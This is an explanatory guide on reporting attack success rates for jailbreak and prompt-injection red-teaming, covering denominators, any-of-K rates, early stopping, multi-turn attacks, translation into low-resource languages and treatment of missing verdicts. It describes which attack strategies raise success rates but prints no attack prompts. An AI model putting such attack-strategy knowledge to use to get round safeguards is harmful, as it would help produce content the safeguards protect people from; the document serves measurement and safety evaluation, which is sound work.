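# How to report jailbreak and red-team success rates with denominators and confidence intervals

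## What an attack success rate measures

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a fraud or a weapon. Many developers also put safeguards around the model, such as filters that screen what users type and what the model writes back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaking as writing and submitting prompts (the input that the system processes) that get around these safeguards, so that the system produces harmful content.

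Red teaming is the organised search for such weaknesses by people acting as attackers, often with help from other AI models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's own tests, describes it as imitating real attacks on complete products, which goes beyond what safety benchmarks for the model alone can cover. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the practice and found that red teams differed in what they tested, who did the testing, what methods they used and what happened to the results, and that their purpose was often vague.

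Red teams traditionally described the failures they found. Many now also report an attack success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found the measure in 66.

An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of trials. A success means that the attack worked, so a lower rate is better for the system. A *request* is one harmful thing that the tester tries to obtain, in whatever wording or language. An *attempt* is one try at a request, and it yields one response or one conversation. The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether the outcome counts as a success. The *denominator* is the number of trials after any exclusions. Anyone who publishes a rate has to state what a trial was and how many there were, but developers seldom do. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and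 Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models, which found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate.

Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used a classifier (a program trained to sort text into safe and unsafe) as a judge, 35 used a language model, 14 searched the response for stock phrases of refusal, and 13 used human annotators. Papers frequently combined these judges, which do not all measure the same thing. In one example, a model asked for fake news writes an obvious joke about a Tesla that runs on pizza and adds that the story is false. A search for refusal phrases counts this as a success because the model did not refuse, but a human reader may well decide that the joke could not plausibly harm anybody. A tester therefore has to decide how much the rate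 should depend on whether the model did as the user asked and how much on whether its output could do damage. Only five of the papers developed their own definition of harmfulness. Another 23 gave none, and most of the others adopted one from earlier work or left it to the judge.

### The observed rate and the quantity behind it

Suppose a tester sends 400 harmful requests to a system and a judge counts 28 of them as successful. The 7% success rate describes only those 400 responses, as scored by that judge. But a developer wants to know how the system will respond to the next harmful request, and a customer wants to know whether it is safer than a competitor's. Both use the observed rate to estimate something they cannot observe directly, which statisticians call the *estimand*.

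*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2025), a NeurIPS position paper by Microsoft employees, explains the distinction with a medical trial. After three years, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive, against 40% of those on the standard one. The difference is beyond dispute as a description of these patients. The claim that patients in general live longer on the new treatment is an inference to a wider population. Calling the treatment superior is also an evaluation, because it assumes that three-year survival is the right measure and that side effects and cost do not outweigh the gain in survival. A claim that one AI system is safer than another, based on two attack success rates, involves the same steps.

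For jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand through a threat model with three parts. There is a distribution *D* of harmful requests, which fixes the requests that matter and how common each one is. There is a criterion *s*, which equals 1 if a response truly counts as a success and 0 if it does not. And there are the conditions of the attack, meaning what the attacker knows, may spend and may try. For a single attempt at each request, and in slightly simplified notation, the estimand for a system *L* is

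α = Pr[ *s*(*L*(*r*), *r*) = 1 ], with the request *r* drawn from *D*,

where *L*(*r*) is the system's response. The tester has neither *D* nor *s*. What the tester has is a list of *n* requests, which stands in for *D*, and a judge *J*, which stands in for *s*. The observed rate is

*A* = (1/*n*) × [ *J*(*L*(*r*₁), *r*₁) + … + *J*(*L*(*r*ₙ), *r*ₙ) ].

In the example above, *A* is 28/400, and α remains unknown.

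The conditions of the attack are easy to overlook because they do not appear in the formula, but they can affect the rate more than anything else. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested several leading models in July 2026 for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded at a rate above 75% in at least one of five areas of misuse. Against xAI's model Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks (6.3%) met that standard, compared with 385 of 500 (77%) that experts had assembled from the same stock of techniques. Kaur draws the general conclusion that a harm rate is always a property of the model together with the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way the tester sampled.

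Even with all of that fixed, *A* will differ from α by chance. Another list of 400 requests from the same source would have given perhaps 22 successes, or 33. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range computed from the data. If the study were repeated many times, a stated share of the ranges computed this way, usually 95%, would contain the true value. That share is not the probability that the true value lies in any one particular range. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for example, reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2%, and Kaur computes a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, so the upper end is about nine times the lower.

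A confidence interval also depends on the estimand, the quantity being estimated. In announcing its report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US standards agency NIST distinguishes a system's performance on one fixed set of questions from its performance across the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the population is wider because it also accounts for which questions happened to be in the set. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set without enough evidence that they differ across the population. NIST worked with tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, but the same distinction applies to a list of harmful requests. Most claims about safety need the wider interval, though the narrower one is enough for a developer who wants to know whether a patch fixed the failures on a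 particular list.

Neither kind of interval accounts for a bad list of requests or a bad judge. If half of the requests are harmless, a larger sample from the same list gives a narrower interval around the wrong success rate.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions, conceptual coherence and measurement validity, that together suffice for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates.

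Conceptual coherence requires that the two estimands be worth comparing. In the medical case, comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would be invalid, however many patients took part. Red teamers do publish similar comparisons, for instance between a success rate that allows hundreds of attempts at each request and one that allows a single attempt.

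Comparisons between categories of harm have the same problem. A higher rate for adult content than for hate speech does not show that the system is more vulnerable on adult content, because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the two sets of requests, and one may be much harder than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues accept a version of the comparison in which each set mirrors what users of a deployed system really ask. The two rates then show how often the system goes wrong on each kind of request in practice, though not that it is inherently weaker on one of them. Lists that dataset authors compiled by rules of thumb support neither conclusion.

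Measurement validity requires that each observed rate be a sound measurement of its estimand, so the requests must be of the kind the tester claims to study. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a large evaluation by Junjie Chu and others on this point. The evaluation used ten requests in each of 16 categories and reported success rates above 80% for political activities on two OpenAI models, although OpenAI's policy forbade such use. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the ten political requests against that policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule. Several only asked whether the model *could* write campaign material. Another reader might classify the requests differently, since so many were borderline, but a rate above 80% on them is still poor evidence that the models broke the policy four times out of five.

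The judge also has to be accurate. If it makes more mistakes on one system's responses than on the other's, two equally safe systems will appear to differ.

Using the same procedure on two versions of a system does not guarantee a valid comparison. If the developer trained the newer version on the test itself, the two scores may no longer measure the same thing. A valid comparison does not always require identical procedures, either. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a test for toxic speech in Canada, where the evaluator needs one definition of toxicity for English and French but different test material in each language. A red team that works in several languages can likewise use different requests in each, but it has to show that the requests are equally demanding before interpreting a difference in success rates between languages.

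An earlier workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), held that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper is more constructive, but its conditions are hard to meet. Few testers can say what distribution their requests represent, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic they could derive one from. A more modest option is for testers to send the same requests to both systems under the same conditions, use a judge whose accuracy they have checked on each system, and limit their claim to requests of that kind.

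### When no rate is needed

Much red teaming does not need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude from their argument red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which looks for examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought of, without trying to count them. If a developer claims that its system cannot be made to give instructions for a certain weapon, one reproducible failure disproves the claim, however many attempts it took.

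Kaur puts this in terms of likelihood ratios, which state how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. One hypothesis might be that a system is capable of producing some output under at least one attack, and the other that it is incapable of doing so under any. If the procedure reports a false failure with probability ε, a reproduced failure favours "capable" by a factor of 1/ε, or 20 if ε is 5%. When failures are rare, a test without any has a ratio close to 1, because a capable system is almost as likely to produce that result as an incapable one. Timm and colleagues likewise say that their results do not guarantee security, although none of their jailbreaks proved universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

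A single failure proves that a system can fail, but it can also be evidence that the system fails rarely. Kaur gives the example of using a 520-prompt test to decide whether a system's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. The tester should expect about five failures at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. Seeing exactly one failure is almost seven times as likely at the lower rate. Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, and the calculation treats the prompts as independent of one another, but the mathematics is easy to check.

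### Two systems and 500 requests

In an invented test of two AI systems, A and B, the testers have 500 harmful requests in two categories, fraud and weapons, and three languages, English, Hindi and Swahili. They wrote the requests separately in each language rather than translating them. Each system gets every request once, so each has 500 requests, 500 attempts and 500 responses. A rate based on one attempt per request is a *one-shot rate*. We assume for now that every response is usable and that the judge makes no mistakes.

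Each combination of category and language is a *cell*, with its own success count and denominator. Cells are in ordinary type, and totals for each language are in bold.

| Language | Category | Requests | A: successes | A: rate | B: successes | B: rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | Fraud | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 39 | 13.0% |
| English | Weapons | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 9 | 9.0% |
| **English** | **Both** | **400** | **28** | **7.0%** | **48** | **12.0%** |
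| Hindi | Fraud | 60 | 12 | 20.0% | 9 | 15.0% |
| Hindi | Weapons | 20 | 3 | 15.0% | 3 | 15.0% |
| **Hindi** | **Both** | **80** | **15** | **18.8%** | **12** | **15.0%** |
| Swahili | Fraud | 15 | 5 | 33.3% | 2 | 13.3% |
| Swahili | Weapons | 5 | 2 | 40.0% | 1 | 20.0% |
| **Swahili** | **Both** | **20** | **7** | **35.0%** | **3** | **15.0%** |

Both systems faced the same requests, so the rates for A and B within a row estimate comparable quantities. Comparisons down a column are less reliable. System A's rate is five times as high in Swahili as in English, which may mean that its safeguards are weak in Swahili, or that whoever wrote the Swahili requests made them easier to get through.

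The denominators also differ widely, so one more success would raise the English fraud rate by a third of a percentage point but the Swahili weapons rate by 20 points.

Which system is safer depends on the language its users write in. A company whose customers write in English would choose A, based on the top of the table. A company with customers in Kenya might prefer B, which has less than half as many failures at the bottom of the table, but that difference is only four requests out of 20.

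## Choosing whether to count requests, attempts or conversations

The testers in the invented example sent each request once, so it made no difference whether they counted requests or attempts. But an attacker who is refused can try again, and many tests allow for this. The same responses then give several success rates, depending on what the testers count, and researchers report any of them under the same name.

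Suppose a tester has *m* requests and makes *n*ᵢ attempts at request *i*, of which *c*ᵢ succeed. Each request also has an unknown probability *p*ᵢ that a single attempt at it succeeds. The one-shot rate estimates the average of these probabilities:

(1/*m*) × [ *p*₁ + … + *p*ₘ ].

The *any-of-K rate* is the share of requests that succeed at least once in *K* attempts. Other names include Top-1, pass@k and ASR@B. Chouldechova and colleagues found that authors use "Top-1" for more than one calculation.

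A tester can also count successful attempts instead of successful requests. The rate pooled over attempts is

(*c*₁ + … + *c*ₘ) / (*n*₁ + … + *n*ₘ),

and the rate averaged over requests is

(1/*m*) × [ *c*₁/*n*₁ + … + *c*ₘ/*n*ₘ ].

If every request gets the same fixed number of attempts, the pooled rate and the averaged rate are equal, and both estimate the one-shot rate. Otherwise, the pooled rate gives the most weight to the requests that the tester tried most often. For example, if one request succeeds on both of its two attempts and another fails on all eight, the pooled rate is 20% and the averaged rate is 50%.

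### From one attempt to K attempts

An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent of one another, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. Repetition helps the attacker only if the wording or the response varies, because a system that always gives the same answer to the same prompt will keep refusing a prompt it has refused once.

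The formula works for a single request's success rate but not for the average one-shot rate of a whole list. If every request on a list succeeds 10% of the time, the any-of-10 rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the one-shot rate is still 10%, but the any-of-10 rate is also 10%, because further attempts change nothing. With independent attempts, every other list with a one-shot rate of 10% has an any-of-10 rate between 10% and 65%.

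Counting a request as a success if any of several attempts works can reverse a ranking. In the invented test, system A complied with 8% of the 300 English fraud requests and system B with 13%. Suppose every attempt has an independent 8% chance of succeeding against A, while B always complies with the same 39 requests and never with the others. With ten attempts per request, the share of requests that succeed at least once would be 57% for A and still 13% for B.

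Chouldechova and colleagues observed the effect in two Llama 2 chat models, using 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the any-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the output more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for many others. The average hardly changed, but even a small chance of success on each attempt can make at least one success in 49 attempts likely.

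Published results for recent models are also well below the values the formula gives. These results come from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads, such as a web page. The arithmetic is the same as for jailbreaks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for one, ten and 100 attempts against Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The news site VentureBeat reports results for one and 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 when it operates a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

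| Model | One attempt | *K* | Formula applied to the average | Reported any-of-*K* rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |

The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some attacks or targets are much easier than others, so repeated attempts soon use up the easy ones. To find the success rate at a large *K*, testers should make all *K* attempts rather than extrapolate from a one-shot rate.

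### Estimating the rate from recorded attempts

A tester who has made *n* attempts at a request can estimate the any-of-*k* rate for any *k* up to *n*. The obvious way is to put *c*/*n* into the formula as *p*, but this gives too low an answer on average, because the formula's curve flattens as *p* rises. An unbiased estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Any particular choice of *k* independent attempts contains only failures with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the average over all choices has that same expected value.

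With two successes in 20 attempts and *k* = 10, ten attempts chosen at random from the 20 miss both successes with probability 10/20 × 9/19, or 24%. The estimate is then 76%, compared with 65% from the formula. If *k* equals *n*, the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. For a list of requests, the tester averages the estimates for each request. A confidence interval for that average must treat the requests, not the attempts, as the sample.

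The estimator comes from research on code generation, where it measures how often at least one of *k* programs works. *CORTEX* (Dinu and Zeba, 2026) applies it to attacks on coding agents and states that the trials must be independent and have the same probability of success for the estimator to be unbiased. An attacker who learns from each refusal violates this condition, as does a tester who decides when to stop by looking at the results.

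### What happens when testers stop at the first success

Many testers stop as soon as a request succeeds, since further attempts cost money. This doesn't affect the any-of-*K* rate, because later attempts could not change the outcome. Testers can also calculate the rate for every smaller *K* by counting the requests that first succeeded within that many attempts. But stopping early distorts any rate that uses the number of attempts as its denominator. The table gives the long-run results for the two lists described above, with up to ten attempts per request.

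| | Every request succeeds 10% of the time | A tenth always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---:|---:|
| One-shot rate | 10% | 10% |
| Any-of-10 rate | 65% | 10% |
| Pooled over attempts, with early stopping | 10% | 1.1% |
| Averaged over requests, with early stopping | 23.5% | 10% |
| Average attempts used per request | 6.5 | 9.1 |

On the second list, each vulnerable request uses one attempt and each safe one uses ten. For 100 requests, that makes ten successes in 910 attempts, and the pooled rate drops to 1.1%. On the first list, the average over requests is wrong instead. It comes out too high because a request that succeeds on the first attempt counts as 100%, with no later failures to lower it. A tester who has stopped early and wants the one-shot rate should use only the first attempt at each request.

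Attempt counts are even harder to interpret in open competitions, such as the large public one for prompt injection that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on. When entrants choose how often to attack each target, a success rate pooled over their attempts depends on how long they kept trying. A target that attracted hundreds of failed attempts by beginners will look safer than one that only a few experts tried. To compare targets, the organisers need to know how many attempts each entrant made at each target.

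### Comparing rates with different values of K

Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed a paper by Huang and others that compared two attacks on a Llama 2 chat model. Huang and others reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack and 0.31 for an established one, and concluded that theirs was more effective. They collected one response per request for the established attack, but 392 per request for their own (eight under each of 49 settings). A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted that response.

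A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. The 0.89 is therefore close to a rate of at least one success in 392 tries, while the 0.31 is a success rate for single tries, so we can't tell from them which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving the established attack 392 tries, using the candidate prompts it generated along the way.

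They also tested repetition without any jailbreak by sending each of the 160 requests from the evaluation by Chu and others, unchanged, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at a very random setting. The any-of-50 rate was 0.83. Chu and others had reported a one-shot rate of 0.31 for the unchanged requests, and 0.88 for the best of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 attempts each. Most of the other jailbreaks stayed below 0.6 on Llama 2. The two teams used different judges, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 are not strictly comparable. Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of refusals will record at least one false success for nearly 40% of the requests that the model refuses all 50 times. Even so, anyone who uses an any-of-50 rate to claim that an attack works should first show that the attack beats sending the unchanged requests 50 times.

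*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared budget for such comparisons, measured in calls to the target, meaning the system under test. Each response the target generates counts as one call, even if several arrive in a batch. Testing of a request stops at the first success or when the budget *B* runs out. The tester then reports the share of requests that succeeded within *B* calls, the average number of calls used, and a curve of the success rate at every smaller budget.

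The curve matters because the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of calls allowed. On 200 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% within five calls and BoN on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, BoN succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. TAP is therefore the better attack for somebody whose account will be blocked after a few suspicious prompts, while BoN is better for somebody with unlimited access.

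He and colleagues chose to count calls to the target because every attack of this kind needs them and a tester can count them exactly, whereas outsiders can only guess at the computation inside a commercial model. Providers also limit calls and may suspend accounts that send suspicious ones. The researchers count calls to the attacker's own models separately because these can outnumber calls to the target. One method in their test succeeded on 98.7% of requests on average with only 3.9 calls to the target, after many more calls to a second model that rewrote the prompts.

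System cards, which developers publish to document a new model's testing, now often state *K*, but its value varies. The results above for Anthropic's models go up to 100 attempts for Opus 4.5 and 200 for Opus 4.6. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Rates for different values of *K* also can't be compared across different tests. A separate VentureBeat article on the Opus 4.8 system card gives a single-attempt rate of 7.03% in a coding environment, which is higher than the 5.5% that the model had within 15 attempts in the other test.

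Success rates measured with different values of *K* can still support a conclusion when the model given fewer attempts has the higher rate. Schneier on Security notes that a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5 did. A model's one-shot rate cannot exceed its any-of-15 rate on the same test, so Opus 5's one-shot rate must have been 2.0% or less. If Sol's one-shot rate had been lower than Opus 5's any-of-15 rate, the comparison would not have shown which model had the lower one-shot rate.

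### When the attempts are in different languages

If a tester translates a request into four languages and counts a success in any of them, the result is an any-of-4 rate. One of the best-known figures on multilingual jailbreaks is a rate of this kind. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages and sent them to the then-current version of GPT-4. They report in the abstract that GPT-4 engaged with the translated requests 79% of the time. That figure (79.04% before rounding) is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of four low-resource languages (those with little available data).

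| Language | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Zulu | 53.08% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% |
| Hmong | 28.85% |
| Guarani | 15.96% |
| **Any of the four** | **79.04%** |

The paper describes an attacker who can choose the language to suit each request, and 79% is the right figure for that attacker. An attacker who writes only in Zulu would have succeeded 53% of the time, and the success rate pooled over all 2,080 attempts is 35%.

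The explanation tends to get lost when others quote the number. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that translation into low-resource languages achieved a 79% success rate while high-resource languages remained below 15%. But the 79% is an any-language rate, while the 15% limit in the original applies to languages taken one at a time. The any-language rates are 79.04% for the low-resource group and 10.96% for the high-resource group, and the highest single-language rates in those groups are 53.08% for Zulu and 6.54% for Hindi. The review is right that GPT-4 was far weaker in the low-resource languages, but 79% greatly overstates the typical rate for one of them.

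### Attempts that are whole conversations

An attacker may also pursue a request over several turns, where a turn is one message and one response. If the tester judges the conversation as a whole, it counts as one attempt, however many turns it has. Counting every turn as a trial would enlarge the denominator with opening messages that weren't meant to succeed on their own.

In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks. They sent 2,006 single-turn prompts to each of 15 commercial models and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-turn attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The models ranked differently on the two rates.

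| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had nearly the same attack success rate on single prompts, but they had the lowest and highest multi-turn rates of all 15 models. A buyer who saw only the single-turn rates would miss this difference.

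The gap between the columns is harder to interpret. A conversation gives the attacker more responses, so some of the rise for Gemini or GPT-5.4 might also have appeared if the testers had repeated the single prompts. More responses cannot explain why all three Nova models did better in conversation, which must be due to the content of the attacks or the way these models handle a conversation. The testers also chose prompts partly because they were known to work, and they tested the models without the filters that a finished product may have. Cisco sells protection against such attacks and says the findings inform its product.

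Conley and Chang pool their multi-turn success rates over attacks rather than conversations. The 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, an average of about 4.8 per conversation. For GPT-5.4, 24.68% of attacks succeeded. About 25% of its conversations contained at least one successful attack if the attacks within a conversation always succeed or fail together, and about 74% did if they are independent.

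The margin of error also depends on whether attacks or conversations are counted. Conley and Chang use the number of attacks, which averages 466 per model and gives GPT-5.4 a margin of about ±4 percentage points. Using the 97 conversations per model instead would make it almost ±9 points. The difference between Nova 2 Lite and Grok would hold with either margin, but the order of the eight models between 7.89% and 16.20% might not.

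### What to report

Testers who publish an any-of-*K* rate should give the value of *K* and the number of requests the rate is based on. They should also report the one-shot rate, since neither rate can be calculated from the other. They should state what counted as an attempt, whether the wording, language or settings changed between attempts, and whether testing stopped at the first success. If the attack used other models to write its prompts, those calls are part of the budget too.

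The median number of attempts to success indicates how much effort an attack takes, provided that it covers all requests and counts those that never succeeded as needing more than *K* attempts. On the list where every request succeeds 10% of the time, the median is seven attempts. Among only the requests that succeed within ten attempts, it is four, which makes the attack look easier than it is. If fewer than half of the requests succeed within *K* attempts, the median should be reported as "more than *K*". An average is less useful because it depends on the budget. He and colleagues count a failed request as *B* calls, so a larger budget raises the average even if the system has not changed.

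Testers should also keep the outcome of every attempt, with its request, language and position in the sequence. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their reanalysis because the existing logs were not detailed enough. For system A and the English fraud requests, a complete statement might read:

> The testers sent each of 300 requests up to ten times, in the same wording, and stopped at the first success. Of these, 24 (8.0%) succeeded on the first attempt and 170 (56.7%) within ten attempts. The median number of attempts needed for a success was nine, counting unsuccessful requests as more than ten. The testers made 2,121 attempts in all.

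## Deciding which results stay in the denominator

So far, every request in the invented test has produced a response the judge could score. In real tests, a connection may fail, a filter may block the prompt, an answer may make no sense, or a request may turn out to be harmless on a second reading. Dropping these trials changes the success rate, often more in one language than in another.

System A complied with seven of the 20 Swahili requests. Suppose that nine of the other 13 responses were refusals and four were unintelligible. If the tester counts those four as failed attacks, the rate is 7/20, or 35%. If the tester drops them, it is 7/16, or 44%. In English, where all of A's answers made sense, the rate is 7% either way. The gap between the two languages is therefore 28 or 37 percentage points, depending on whether the tester keeps or drops the unintelligible responses.

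Keeping the four unintelligible answers in the denominator assumes that they are of no use to an attacker, while dropping them assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the other 16 if they had made sense. Results are *missing at random* if, within a group, the chance of losing a result doesn't depend on what it would have been. That is doubtful here, because a model that replies with gibberish may not have understood the request.

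A tester who doesn't want to make either assumption can give best-case and worst-case bounds. With *s* successes and *u* missing verdicts among *n* trials, the rate must lie between

*s*/*n* and (*s* + *u*)/*n*.

For system A in Swahili, the bounds are 35% to 55%. Their width is *u*/*n*, the share of verdicts that are missing, so a larger test narrows them only if that share falls. The bounds leave out the uncertainty from the choice of requests, so they are not a confidence interval.

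System B complied with three of the 20 Swahili requests. If all its answers were readable, its 15% is below A's lower bound, so B did better regardless of what A's four unreadable answers said. If five of B's answers had been unreadable, its bounds would be 15% to 40%, and it would be unclear which system did better.

The relevant figure for somebody using system A today is 35%, because the four answers did no harm. The upper bound matters more to a developer who is about to improve the model's Swahili, since a more fluent model might comply with those four requests.

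### Errors and filters

When a request gets no response because of an error in the API (the interface through which a program reaches the model), the tester should send it again, up to a limit set beforehand. Dropping the trials that still get no response assumes that the errors are unrelated to the content. That assumption would be wrong if long answers time out, because refusals tend to be short and the lost answers would mostly be compliant ones. Counting these trials as failed attacks lowers the measured success rate, so an unreliable connection can make the model look safer than it is.

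*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings. Only 0.7% were invalid or missing, and the paper treated these as missing at random. This assumption makes little difference for the Grok configurations, whose success rates went up to 28.1%. DeepSeek's rates were only about 3%, so if 0.7% of its responses were also excluded, counting them all as successful jailbreaks would raise its rate by almost a quarter.

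API errors had a larger effect when the team repeated the analysis on a second dataset, because they led it to exclude eight Gemini configurations altogether. On the first dataset, 22 of 61 configurations (36%) were most vulnerable in English, and none of the 22 was a Gemini model. On the second, 22 of 53 (42%) were. This rise may be due entirely to the smaller denominator, since with the eight missing configurations included, the share could have been anywhere from 36% (22/61) to 49% (30/61).

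If the tester is studying the whole product, a request blocked by an outside filter belongs in the denominator as a failed attack. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests in each of two languages. The filter blocks 40 in English and 10 in Swahili. The model then complies with 12 of the 60 remaining English requests and 18 of the 90 remaining Swahili ones. The product has failed on 12% of the English requests and 18% of the Swahili ones, but dropping the blocked requests gives 20% for both and hides the weaker filtering in Swahili. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that filters built around English become much less accurate on prompts adapted to African languages.

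To study the model alone, testers should switch the filter off. The requests that pass a filter are a biased sample, because the filter removes the ones that are easiest to recognise, which the model might also have refused. Some services report a block as an ordinary error, so testers should check what each error code means before resending or dropping a request.

### Answers that miss the point

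Models also give readable answers that have nothing to do with the request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares scoring rules on a low-resource-language attack, using 50 requests to each of three models. Of the 150 results, a keyword rule counted 144 as successes, a fine-tuned scorer counted 94, and a third scorer counted four. The attack ranked first of eight under the first two rules and last under the third. Many responses treated the prompt as a translation exercise. Of Vicuna's 50 responses, 31 only translated the request back into English.

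Such an answer gives the attacker nothing new, so it should normally stay in the denominator as a failed attack. Some studies count it as a success. *Minionese* (2026) counts a response as a success unless its classifier labels it a refusal, then divides the number of successes by all harmful prompts in the cell. Under this rule, system A's Swahili success rate would be 55%, the worst-case bound, if the classifier did not mistake A's four unintelligible answers for refusals.

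Dropping irrelevant answers also biases the results, because such answers are more common in some languages. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that GPT-4 at the time gave relevant answers to about 80% of prompts in low-resource languages and almost 100% in high-resource ones. Dropping the irrelevant answers would raise the low-resource success rate by a quarter and barely change the high-resource rate.

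Excluding answers in the wrong language is risky for the same reason. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four fairly small models answered in English 3.5% of the time when the prompt was in Chinese or Hindi, and 10.7% when it was in Igbo or Swahili. An exclusion rule would remove about three times the share of answers for Igbo and Swahili, although harmful instructions in English may be just as useful to an attacker.

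Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* records these responses better by giving its judge a separate verdict, "confused", for incoherent answers, answers in the wrong language and attempts to translate the prompt. Readers who would treat such answers differently can then recalculate the rate.

A separate check can also show whether misunderstanding explains a result. Zhang and colleagues found that Grok models were more vulnerable in English than in Bengali, with success rates of 22.0% and 12.3%. To test whether the models looked safer in Bengali only because they had not understood the prompts, the researchers had another model look for signs of incomprehension in the responses. It found them in 2.2% of the responses, and correcting for them changed the success rates by less than 1%. English remained six to nine points above every low-resource language.

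Some researchers exclude refusals from the denominator and report harmful responses as a share of the rest. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) gives the rate both ways. For Aya 101 in English, harmful responses were 60% of all responses and 63% of those that were not refusals. The two rates are close because the model rarely refused. But GPT-4o Mini refused 47% of English prompts and 1% of Yoruba ones. Excluding its refusals would almost double its English rate and hardly change its Yoruba rate, so the comparison between languages would omit most of the benefit of its English safeguards.

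### Unclear verdicts

Judges can also fail to reach a verdict. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) sent 500 prompts in each of 12 Indic languages to ten models. Their judge, GPT-4o, labelled 18.7% of the 60,000 responses unsafe and 12.4% ambiguous.

| Treatment of ambiguous responses | All ten models | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep and count as not unsafe | 18.7% | 49.5% |
| Drop | 21.3% | about 71% |
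| Keep and count as unsafe | 31.1% | about 79% |

The first row is right only if the responses the judge was unsure about are all harmless, and the second only if they are unsafe as often as the others. Neither condition is obviously true. A judge may be unsure because the response is borderline or because the judge reads the language badly. If the language is the problem, the unclear verdicts will be concentrated in the languages where the test is already weakest.

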